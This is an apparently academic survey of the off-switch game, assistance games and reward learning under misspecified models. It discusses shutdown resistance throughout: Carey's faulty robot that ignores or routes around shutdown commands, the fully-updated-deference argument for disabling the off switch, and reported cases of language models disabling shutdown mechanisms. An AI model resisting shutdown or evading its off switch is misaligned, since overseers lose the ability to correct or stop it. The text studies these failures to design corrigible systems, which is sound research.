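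This argument assumes that the robot's expected reward equals the real average reward. That is true if the prior and the human model are correct, but otherwise the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

To test misspecification, Milli and colleagues simulated choices among 10 actions with 10 features, drawing all the weights and feature values at random from a standard normal distribution. They set the human's temperature to 2 (an inverse temperature of β = 0.5). The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood weights, which make the orders so far most probable, instead of the posterior mean. A wrong β does no harm here because it scales all the weights equally, which leaves the best action the same. With the posterior mean, a wrong β changes how much the orders count relative to the prior, which can change the robot's action.

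In the next experiment, the robot had either too many features or too few. With too many, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct features, and still reached the largest possible advantage. With too few, it obeyed less often than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning Alice would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

The harm can be large. In a rough calculation for the same settings, a robot that knows all ten weights earns about 4.7 per choice, and following Alice's orders, mistakes included, earns roughly 3. A robot that sees only one of the ten features earns about 1.2, however well it has learned that feature's weight. Following Alice's orders earns more than this because the orders, though noisy, take all ten features into account.

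### Ten orders as a test

Milli and colleagues also found that the robot can notice missing features when it receives an order that makes no sense under any weights. Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance from a table. Among ten actions, only the one that goes nearest to the table and the one that stays farthest from it can ever be best. If Alice orders one of the other eight, no weight explains the order, and the robot won't follow it.

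"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot that estimates reward weights by maximum likelihood, with a cap on their size, obeys the first order it receives if and only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice. With enough features, such weights exist for nearly every order. A robot with the right features should therefore almost always obey a first order, and a refusal suggests that its features are wrong. This test doesn't work for a robot that uses the posterior mean, because it may refuse even a sensible first order if its prior favors a different action.

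The test goes as follows:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If this matches the order nearly every time, the robot starts acting on its own estimate.
4. If not, it assumes that its features are inadequate and goes on obeying.

In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test resembles the predictive checks in the example of the woman with the laptop, but it doesn't require anyone to record the missing feature. Researchers have since looked for a similar warning sign in how people push a robot arm.

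Each of ten randomly drawn actions described by nine features is best under some set of weights, just as each corner of a triangle is the farthest point in some direction, so a robot with nine of the ten features passes the test even though it is missing one. This does little harm on average in the simulations, because such a robot still earns about 4.5 per choice. It would do more harm if the missing feature mattered far more than the others, as the writing on Alice's papers does.

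*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another way a robot with a broken model can pass the test. Suppose the robot can't tell filing papers from binning them and records both as "clear the desk". Alice orders it ten times to file the papers. The robot correctly predicts "clear the desk" each time and concludes that its model is good. When it later decides for itself to clear the desk, it bins the papers. If it instead confused shutting down with another action, it could ignore shutdown commands for ever.

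### A sign error

Carey's main examples concern a bug in the reward function. In the simplest, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, but the robot initially considers both values equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't know that this could have happened.

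A robot with the error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both of which are better than 1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the human orders and however much it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the human does, and is at best about −1.05.

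If the human can also give a shutdown command after the robot has set out on the risky path but before the damage occurs, the faulty robot carries on anyway. Shutting down is worth 0, and the robot still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. It is in the same position as the robot that considers only +4 and +1, because although its prior over θ is correct, it cannot compute a reward of −50 from any θ.

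Carey chose the numbers, and whether the result is positive or negative depends on them. If the chance of an error were below about 6 per cent, the original game would have a positive value even without a shutdown command. But the robot would refuse to shut down however likely the error was, because it assigns the error zero probability.

Carey then replaces the robot's judgement with a hard-coded rule that it must shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action, then command a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

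This works until the robot finds a path that avoids the point where it can receive the command. The faulty robot expects the human to make occasional mistakes, so it sees a small chance that she will shut it down for no good reason, and it takes the detour. The expected value is then negative again. Carey tries several repairs:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one, and the game is worth 0.
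- **Compensation.** On shutdown, the robot receives whatever it would otherwise have expected to earn, an idea that Stuart Armstrong calls utility indifference. The robot then has no strong reason to prefer either path, so trivial considerations decide. If the detour costs it slightly more, it stays where the human can reach it. If the detour earns it slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the parts of the shutdown button, it takes the detour.
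- **Exact indifference.** If the designer removes even these small differences, the robot has no preferred action. It could defer to the human whenever there is a tie, but then it would defer every time shutdown was possible, which defeats the purpose of letting it decide anything.

Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors. He wants a small module that programmers can verify separately, that overrides everything else, and that the robot has some reason to keep even if the rest of its model is wrong. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within assistance games, but he doesn't construct one.

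### When the robot has learned all it can

Carey's robot has a bug, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that the robot would eventually stop deferring even if its program ran as intended. This argument is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that in the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are informative. In the example of the papers, if Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, asking her is worth 1.7, but the robot would expect 2 if it could disable its switch and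 read the papers first.

In a longer-term version, the robot considers three equally likely human goals that are incompatible with each other. Pursuing the right one is worth 1 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, so guessing has an expected value of 1/3. If the robot lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, but less efficiently, for a value of 0.6. Between these two options, it should accept shutdown. But it could also resist shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is theirs, and then pursue that goal for a value of 1.

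Making human behaviour uninformative, so that the robot could never find out which goal is right, would not help, because the robot would then have no reason to think that people know better than it does. It would average over its remaining uncertainty, which, as with the coffee robot, amounts to having a fixed reward.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. People try to switch it off and point out that it still has something to learn from them. It asks for their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Because all its candidate rewards are about paperclips, their answer removes its uncertainty without making it any safer.

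Defenders of assistance games reply that the paperclip example goes wrong because the AI gave the true reward a probability of zero from the start. If the true reward is among the candidates and the human model is right, a robot that has learned everything knows what people want. If it then refuses to shut down, that is because shutting down would be worse for people by their own standards. In the example with three goals, resisting shutdown does lead to the best outcome for people.

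On this view, the remedy is a broader prior. When Alexander's article appeared, Stuart Russell responded that the AI would let itself be switched off in the end, for the reasons given in the original work. He stressed that the AI starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. Russell also rejected the complaint that learning human values just moves the problem up a level. He said that if someone asks for the square root of a number with a trillion digits, writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, even though it isn't yet the answer.

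Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that this helps with shutdown. If the rule is perfect, the AI will do what people want and will have no need to let them stop it. If the rule is flawed, the AI will learn the wrong thing from people, pursue it, and still not let them stop it.

Defenders also argue that people who switch off a robot may repair and restart it rather than carry on without its help. Shutdown could then be worth nearly 1 instead of 0.6, and the robot would have little reason to resist. They add that a well-designed robot shouldn't hurry to finish learning. If it has a billion years to act on what it learns, it can spend a thousand of them on one question even if the answer has only a slightly better than one in a million chance of doubling the value of the rest.

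Both arguments assume that the robot can still recognise its mistake. If it considers only reward functions that value only paperclips, it expects a repaired version of itself to make something else, and it counts that as a loss. Another thousand years of study would teach it more about which colour the paperclips should be, but not that paperclips are the wrong goal.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone can write a prior that includes the true reward and a human model good enough to find it. A prior over all computable reward functions is easy to describe, but nobody can do exact Bayesian inference with it. Carey made the same point about the off-switch theorems, arguing that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that the approximations needed to make this practical would also have to be free of serious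 mistakes. Researchers have since run assistance games with far more goals than the handful in these examples, though a large set of goals can still leave out the right one.

There is also a practical objection to relying on a good prior. Someone who had one could use it to learn human preferences first and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful agent, so they would not have to trust the agent while it was still learning.

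### What newer results assume about the prior

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that a robot will defer under weaker or more realistic conditions than those in the original game. Most make an assumption that keeps the true reward in the robot's hypothesis space.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) represents the robot's belief with two binary variables, whether the human prefers the action to the off switch and whether she is rational. Because there are only two possible preferences, the robot can rule out the true one only if it is completely certain of the other. This makes the game easy to solve, but the model can't represent a robot that is unsure how good an action is and has never considered that it might be bad.

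In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a set of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses them to update its belief about her utility function (called her reward function so far), then acts, does nothing or defers. Benavoli et al. prove that if she never errs, deferring is at least as good as acting or doing nothing. If she sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of her utility function should never defer, and an uncertain robot should defer only if the expected benefit outweighs the loss from her mistakes.

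Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used an approximate posterior deferred in some cases, and the quality of the approximation made little difference. They conclude that designers should not have robots learn human utility with models that give only point predictions.

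Their prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A normal distribution never rules out a value, so the robot always gives some probability to the human preferring the status quo to its proposal. The robot with only +4 and +1 on its list is also uncertain, but it rules out every other value, which a Gaussian process cannot do. The simulations also drew the human's utility function from a Gaussian process, so the true function was always one that the prior allowed for.

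The proofs also assume that the human and the robot both know the prior. An earlier version of the work, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), says that this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications and leaves the question of how the results depend on the prior to future work.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be impossible to correct even when the true goal is in its hypothesis space. In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. She wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

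Suppose she wants A, and the robot gives A a prior probability of 0.2. She puts her block at the side. That is the only correct move if she wants A and one of two if she wants B, so ordinary inference doubles the odds of A and raises its probability to 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the probability of B would have risen to 1. The robot builds B regardless of her move whenever the prior probability of A is below one third. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because even a perfectly rational person who wants B might start at the side.

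Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her move with its response in mind. If she wanted B, putting her block on top would be the safer choice, because even a naive robot would then be certain what to do. So if she puts it at the side, she must want A. As her assumed rationality increases, the robot's belief in A approaches certainty from any prior above zero. She can now get either shape, which is what they mean by calling the robot corrigible.

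The proof again requires the true goal to be on the list and both players to know the prior. If she wants a tower of four blocks, which is not on the list, she puts her block on top. The robot then becomes certain that she wants B and puts the last block at the side. It would make the same mistake with ordinary inference, so the better method makes no difference.

Another group of papers derives deference from something other than uncertainty about the reward. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight. The original off-switch game is a special case, but here the AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it learns from. The result depends on whether those rewards make asking worthwhile in the situations where it matters, not on whether a prior over rewards includes the true one.

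Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the agent's objective into five parts: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in a lower-weighted part can make up for a loss in a higher-weighted one. Carey's sign error in the task reward could not make this agent disobey a shutdown command, but the same error in the part that rewards deference could. Nayebi proves a guarantee that allows for small average errors in the parts the agent has to learn, but a reversed sign is too large an error for the guarantee to cover.

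Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design from the opposite starting point. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If obeying the shutdown command and finishing the task are valued on the same scale, a sufficiently valuable task can always outweigh the command. They therefore give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that the robot considers the task only when choosing between options that comply equally well with the instruction. The robot's preference for shutdown then depends on what the human has just said, and they note that this dependence is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

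## A robot arm corrected about something it cannot represent

A person working beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. If the arm carries a cup too high, she presses down on the arm, and the robot adjusts its reward to keep the cup lower for the rest of the trip. But a push on an arm with seven joints changes many things at once, and the robot can learn only about the ones it measures.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a person pushes a robot to correct something it has no feature for. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the work to demonstrations. In one of their examples, the robot measures only a cup's distance from the table. A person turns the arm to keep the cup upright, but this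 also moves the arm up or down, and the robot interprets that movement as a preference about the cup's distance from the table.

The usual learning rule invites this mistake. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one she wants. If Φ_R holds the feature totals of the planned path and Φ_D those of the bent one, the new weights are

w′ = w + α(Φ_D − Φ_R),

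where α sets the size of the step. (The papers use costs, which are rewards with the opposite sign, so their version has a minus.) Suppose α = 0.5 and her push lowers the path's total height above the table by 2. The weight on height drops by 1, and the robot replans a path closer to the table. She never wanted that, so she has to push the arm back up, and the robot learns from that push too. In the paper's example, the arm's path began to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues call this unintended learning.

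### Treating β as unknown

Their remedy starts from the Boltzmann model. Most methods fix β before seeing any data. Bobu and colleagues put it in the posterior alongside the weights. For a demonstrated trajectory ξ,

P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(w, β) exp(β wᵀφ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β wᵀφ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over the trajectories ξ′ that she could have shown instead.

If ξ is close to the best trajectory under some w, a high β fits it best. If ξ is mediocre under w, a low β fits better, because a high β puts most of the probability on better trajectories. So when the best-fitting β is low under every w, the person looks careless whatever the robot assumes she wants. She may be careless, or she may be doing something sensible that the robot's features do not describe.

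A low β also limits what the robot learns. At β = 0, every candidate gives every trajectory the same probability, so the posterior over w equals the prior. Tempering has a similar effect, but someone has to choose its learning rate by other means. Here β changes what each candidate predicts, so the data can provide evidence for or against a high β.

If β is low while the robot is carrying something with a person, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask what she means. If the robot is doing its own job and she occasionally corrects it, they think it may be better to disregard corrections it can't explain. In the obedience test of Milli and colleagues, by contrast, a robot keeps obeying orders it can't explain.

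### Why the weights need a fixed length

The weights and β enter the formula only as a product, so a weight of 10 on height with β = 0.1 predicts exactly the same behaviour as a weight of 1 with β = 1. If the weight vector could have any length, the robot could explain the same demonstration with any positive β by rescaling the weights, and the value of β would mean nothing. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1. The direction of w then describes how she trades one feature off against another, and β measures how strongly those trade-offs show in her behaviour.

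This also removes the zero weight vector, which describes someone who doesn't care about any of the features, from the list of hypotheses. The robot can then represent such a person only by a β near 0, which is also how it represents someone who cares a great deal about a feature missing from its model.

The size of β also depends on units. If the robot measured all its distances in centimetres instead of metres, its feature totals would be 100 times larger and the fitted β would be 100 times smaller. So no single value of β counts as low in every case. Bobu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

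### Certain of the goal, with a low β

The posterior can strongly favor one candidate even when the estimated β is low for all of them. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, show this with a simulated arm that a person steers from a keyboard. The robot guesses which of its known goals the person is heading for and helps to steer there. In one test, the arm followed the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The posterior probability of one of the listed goals quickly went to 1, but the estimated β stayed low for all of them.

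The reason is the same normalisation that hid the contradiction between Alice's two proxies for wet and dry grass. Suppose the robot knows a green goal and a purple one. Even with perfect steering from now on, the trip's total reward would be 30 units lower than that of the best trip to the green goal, or 40 lower than that of the best trip to the purple one. Both goals are poor explanations, but with β fixed at 1, green is ahead by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1.

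Zurek and colleagues estimate β for each goal as

β̂ = tk / (2 × extra cost),

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of quantities the person controls at each step. With t = 10 and k = 3, green gets 30/60 = 0.5. Their robot leaves the person a share of the control equal to 1/β̂, or all of it if β̂ is below 1, so here it does not interfere. Had the extra cost been 3, β̂ would have been 5, and the robot would have done 80 per cent of the steering. In their experiments, this arm did better than earlier methods when the person wanted something new, and about as well when the goal was on the list.

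### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot could represent three features: how efficiently it moved, its distance from the table, and how far it came inside a safety zone around the laptop. To make the joint posterior computable, the researchers considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. They approximated the set of all trajectories a person could have demonstrated with 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for randomly drawn weights.

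The robot inferred the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations in which people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop. The other two came too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 made the robot more certain of the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. This is reasonable because the demonstrations as a group were less reliable than the best ones.

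The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. The posterior spread over all 19 weight vectors, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β. Pooling the demonstrations shifted the probability toward even lower values.

### The effort of a push

Going through a grid of weights and β values takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues estimate β first, without using the weights. They assume the person decides which features the path should have and then looks for the easiest push that produces them. If a much easier push would have changed the robot's features in the same way, the person was probably trying to change something else.

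Write u for her push, which consists of k joint torques, and ‖u‖² for its effort. The Boltzmann model gives

P(u | Φ_D, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū,

where λ is the weight she gives to effort and the integral runs over all the pushes ū that would have produced the same features Φ_D. The reward has dropped out because all these pushes lead to the same features and therefore earn the same reward.

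Nobody can compute the integral exactly, so the researchers approximate the integrand by a bell curve around its highest point, the least-effort push u\*. The width of the curve in each of the k directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√β. The integral is then roughly a constant times β^(−k/2) exp(−βλ‖u\*‖²), and the log-likelihood is, up to another constant,

(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²).

Its derivative with respect to β is k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²). Setting this to zero gives

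β̂ = k / ( 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) ).

Suppose a push has two components, down and sideways, so k = 2, and let λ = 1. The robot's only feature is height, which depends on the downward component. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways takes an effort of 9 + 1 = 10. Pushing straight down would have lowered the arm just as far with an effort of 9, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 1) = 1. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways also takes an effort of 10, but an effort of 1 would have lowered the arm just as far. This gives β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.11, so the person probably wasn't pushing to lower the arm.

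### From β to a smaller step

The robot still needs a way to judge whether 0.11 is low. To calibrate that judgment, Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people and asked each to push the arm once during a run, to change its height above the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been with different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017), and close to zero otherwise. Pushes meant to correct a feature outside the set still noticeably changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

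These recordings gave two distributions of β̂ for each feature, one for pushes the robot could explain and one for pushes it couldn't. During a task, the robot compares a new β̂ with both and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that its features explain the push. The learning rule becomes

w′ = w + αq(Φ_D − Φ_R).

The factor q, which lies between 0 and 1, combines the probability just described with a comparison of two explanations for the feature change. In the first, the robot's features explain the push, so the change should earn reward under the new weights. In the second, they don't, and the robot treats the change as random noise around its planned path. Because q depends on w′, the robot solves the equation numerically. When q = 1, the update follows the usual rule. In the tilted cup example, q = 0.1 would lower the weight on height by 0.1 instead of 1.

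The method needs this calibration. Besides λ, it has a setting for the spread of the random noise. Bobu and colleagues report that if this setting is too high or too low, q goes to 1 for every push and the robot never detects a misfit. They had no automatic way to choose the setting.

### What people noticed

In the main user study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it learned. The study had a two-by-two design in which the robot either used the usual rule or estimated β, and either had or lacked the feature that people were correcting. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path to teach and, in the tasks with a missing feature, also asked them to correct any other unwanted change in the arm's path.

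Regret here is the difference between the feature totals of the arm's actual path and those of the best path under the true weights. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001) and made the learned weights change less over the task (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two rules (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no measurable harm.

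Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046) when asked, for example, whether they had had to undo their own corrections. Their ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the task did not differ significantly between the rules. This fits what the method can do, since a robot with no feature for the angle of the cup can avoid learning something false about the table but can't learn to keep the cup upright.

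The conditions were favourable because objects stayed in the same places throughout and the pushes were about the cup's height and angle, two of the three things the researchers had calibrated the robot on. Someone correcting a robot at home may want something it wasn't calibrated for.

### Away from the body, away from the laptop

Bobu and colleagues also report a case where their method fails. They again asked 12 people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but this time the person stood somewhere else. Some demonstrations now also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with a high β that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people took a short route that ignored the laptop, and one of these routes gave a low β under every weight vector. When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations together, β stayed fairly low, though it was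 somewhat higher for the laptop than for anything else.

The earlier example of the woman at the table shows how much correlation it takes to hide the missing feature. She cares only about her body, and the robot represents only the laptop. The numbers stay the same, but the robot now fixes the laptop weight at +1 and estimates β from how often she takes the path farther from the laptop.

| Choices with body and laptop on the same side | Choices of the path farther from the laptop | Estimated β |
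|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 57.6% | 0.31 |
| 80% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 100% | 88.1% | 2.00 |

A woman who cared only about the laptop, with a true weight of 1, would produce an estimate of 1. At 80 per cent, the robot can't distinguish her from the woman who doesn't care about the laptop. At 100 per cent, it estimates a higher laptop weight for the woman who doesn't care. Her estimate falls to zero only where the laptop carries no information about her body.

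More pushes on the arm don't necessarily show which of two adjacent objects matters, because pushing the arm doesn't separate them. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person changes the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion in extended reality while she moves objects, until she finds the motion acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the objects she moved can explain why she now accepts it. In the paper's test, a cup that didn't matter stood next to a laptop that the arm had to avoid. None of the four models compared could single out the laptop from example movements of the arm. When the examples moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right region to avoid, two learned a region that was too wide, and the fourth failed. The researchers made all the examples themselves and have not yet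 tested the method with users. The method also needs a record of every object that might matter, so in the case of the woman at the table, the scene description would have to include her body.

### More features, fewer alarms

Adding features to fix a missing one makes the next missing feature harder to notice. In the example with two-component pushes, suppose the robot gains a second feature for its sideways position. The push she made is then the only one that produces exactly the observed change in both features, so u\* = u, the denominator is zero and β̂ is infinite. The same is true of any other push she could make, so the robot treats them all as perfectly efficient, even those meant to correct something it has no feature for.

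Bobu and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating β for one feature at a time, which they do because people tend to change several features by accident. But each extra feature adds another direction that a push may happen to match. If the robot had 18 features whose directions were spaced 10 degrees apart, every push would lie within 5 degrees of one of them. For a push with an effort of 10, the best match would have a β̂ of at least 13. The clumsy attempt to level the cup, which scored 0.11 when height was the only feature, would look like a deliberate attempt to change one of the 18 features.

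The researchers consider this the biggest limitation of their approach, and they expect it to apply to any expressive hypothesis space. In such a space, one demonstration is never enough, because some candidate will explain it. The robot needs many varied demonstrations, so that a wrong candidate that fits one will fail on another. In the pooled result for the body and the laptop, for example, β fell only because some people ignored the laptop. If everyone had stood where the two distances rose and fell together, 1,200 demonstrations would have been no better than 12.

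Spoken corrections can carry information that a push lacks. For example, "keep it away from me" and "keep it away from the laptop" mean different things even when the arm's path would be the same. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to check whether its current features cover a spoken correction, and to write a new feature if they don't.

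### The reward or the person

Bobu and colleagues also concede that a low β doesn't reveal whether the hypothesis space or the Boltzmann model is wrong. For example, someone with a weak shoulder may always push at an awkward angle. Her β̂ will be low even for features the robot can represent, and a robot calibrated on other people will tend to ignore her corrections.

A milder version of this appeared in their own data. They asked the 12 demonstrators to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's features. The robot adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration drops to the tabletop at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. After a single such demonstration, the posterior had no clear peak, though all 12 together pointed to the right weights. β would be the same whether people wanted the lowest possible total and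 demonstrated it badly, or meant a gradual descent by "close to the table", which the feature described poorly.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address a related ambiguity between a feature that doesn't matter to someone and one they failed to attend to. They replace the single β with a separate βᵢ for each feature. Fixing the length of w no longer separates β from the weights, because each feature now has its own product βᵢwᵢ. If the laptop's product is near zero, demonstrations alone cannot show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (wᵢ is small) or was too busy keeping the cup level to think about it (βᵢ is small).

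Their robot therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. To judge this, it compares the demonstrations with those of simulated demonstrators, some of whom optimise the feature and some of whom ignore it. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that attend to it. When it learns from both sets, it assigns the named feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones.

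In simulations, this recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real arm. The true reward of the paths the robot would choose, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations. Much of this difference came from how the robot weighted the data. Without the separate values of β, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, and with them, the differences between the ways of asking were no longer significant. The study gave the robot the right feature to name, so it did not test whether the robot could find that feature from people's own demonstrations.

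*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to choose pairs of paths for the person to compare. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features and discards its beliefs about the neglected ones. After five questions in simulation, this method earned 13 per cent more reward than standard active learning. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the robot discards a weight it had learned correctly and must use some of its questions to relearn it.

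Both methods select from a list of named features. They could detect that someone neglected the laptop while teaching, but if the robot never records its distance from the person, they have no data on how that distance varied.

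## When the model of the human is wrong

A robot that has a feature for everything a person cares about can still learn the wrong reward if its model of the human is wrong. The posterior can concentrate on a false reward even though the hypothesis space includes the true one.

Steinhardt and Evans raised this problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They argue that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals, but that this accuracy doesn't carry over to a model's unobserved variables, which in IRL are the preferences and beliefs behind a person's actions.

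One of their worries is that the data may cover only a short stretch of each person's life. Suppose a student spends Tuesday evening memorising irregular verbs instead of watching a film. She wants to pass an exam in June, and passing it is one of the rewards the robot considers. But the robot models her as choosing whatever gives her the most reward that evening. Under this model, a student who cares only about the exam would be equally likely to do either, while one who enjoys verbs would study, so each evening of study makes the robot more confident that she enjoys verbs. Rohin Shah, who included the essay in a series on value learning, noted that this worry would disappear if the robot had her entire policy, including what she would do if the exam were cancelled.

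A person's false beliefs can mislead the robot in the same way. Suppose the person in the coffee example doesn't mind the rug, so that w = 0, but wrongly believes that a door on the short way is locked, so she always takes the long way. With β = 0.5, after ten trips the robot gives the careful candidate, w = 3, a probability of 99.7 per cent, and the true candidate about 7 in a million. The theorems about the closest wrong candidate apply here unchanged, because they concern each candidate's predictions, which depend on both the reward and the human model.

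### The peanuts she didn't notice

A person may also overlook one of her options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) opens with a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

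Suppose the robot considers three possibilities with equal priors and β = 1: the plain pack is worth 2 more to her, the packs are worth the same, or the flashy pack is worth 2 more. Since she sees only the flashy pack, she would buy it in all three cases, so her purchase is no evidence for any of them. But the robot gives the purchase a probability of 0.119 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and 0.881 in the third. After five shopping trips, it considers it about 22,000 times more likely that she prefers the flashy pack than that she prefers the plain one. Estimating β would not reveal the mistake, because she buys the same pack every time and looks like someone who never errs.

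The error comes from the choice set, the options the robot assumes the person chose from. The Boltzmann formula sums over these options. If a robot asks someone to compare two trajectories, it knows the choice set because it supplied both options. But when someone gives a demonstration or writes a proxy reward, the robot has to guess what else they could have done.

If the person chooses an option outside the set the robot assumes she has, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases where her choice lies in both her set and the robot's. They label each class of cases with a letter and a number. In the A classes, the best option across both sets is available to her, and in the B classes, only the robot's set contains it. The number is 1 if the robot's set is part of hers, 2 if hers is part of the robot's, and 3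 if each contains something the other lacks. There is no class B1, because if the robot's set is part of hers, it can't contain an option that hers lacks.

They tested the classes in four gridworlds of 20 × 20 squares, where a robot has up to 35 steps to get from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right. The reward depends on lava, on reaching the goal (always worth 2) and on the number of steps. The robot's prior always included the true weights. For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets in each gridworld. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in her own set. The robot used the wrong set to update its beliefs from that demonstration, then planned for the average reward under those beliefs. Regret is the true reward this robot lost compared with one that used the right choice set. It can be negative, because a wrong choice set sometimes makes the robot more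 confident in the truth.

| Class | Robot's choice set | Best option | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lacks some of her options | In both sets | 0.040 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Has extra options | In both sets | −0.040 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Lacks some and has extra ones | In both sets | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Has extra options | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Lacks some and has extra ones | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 | 6.38 |

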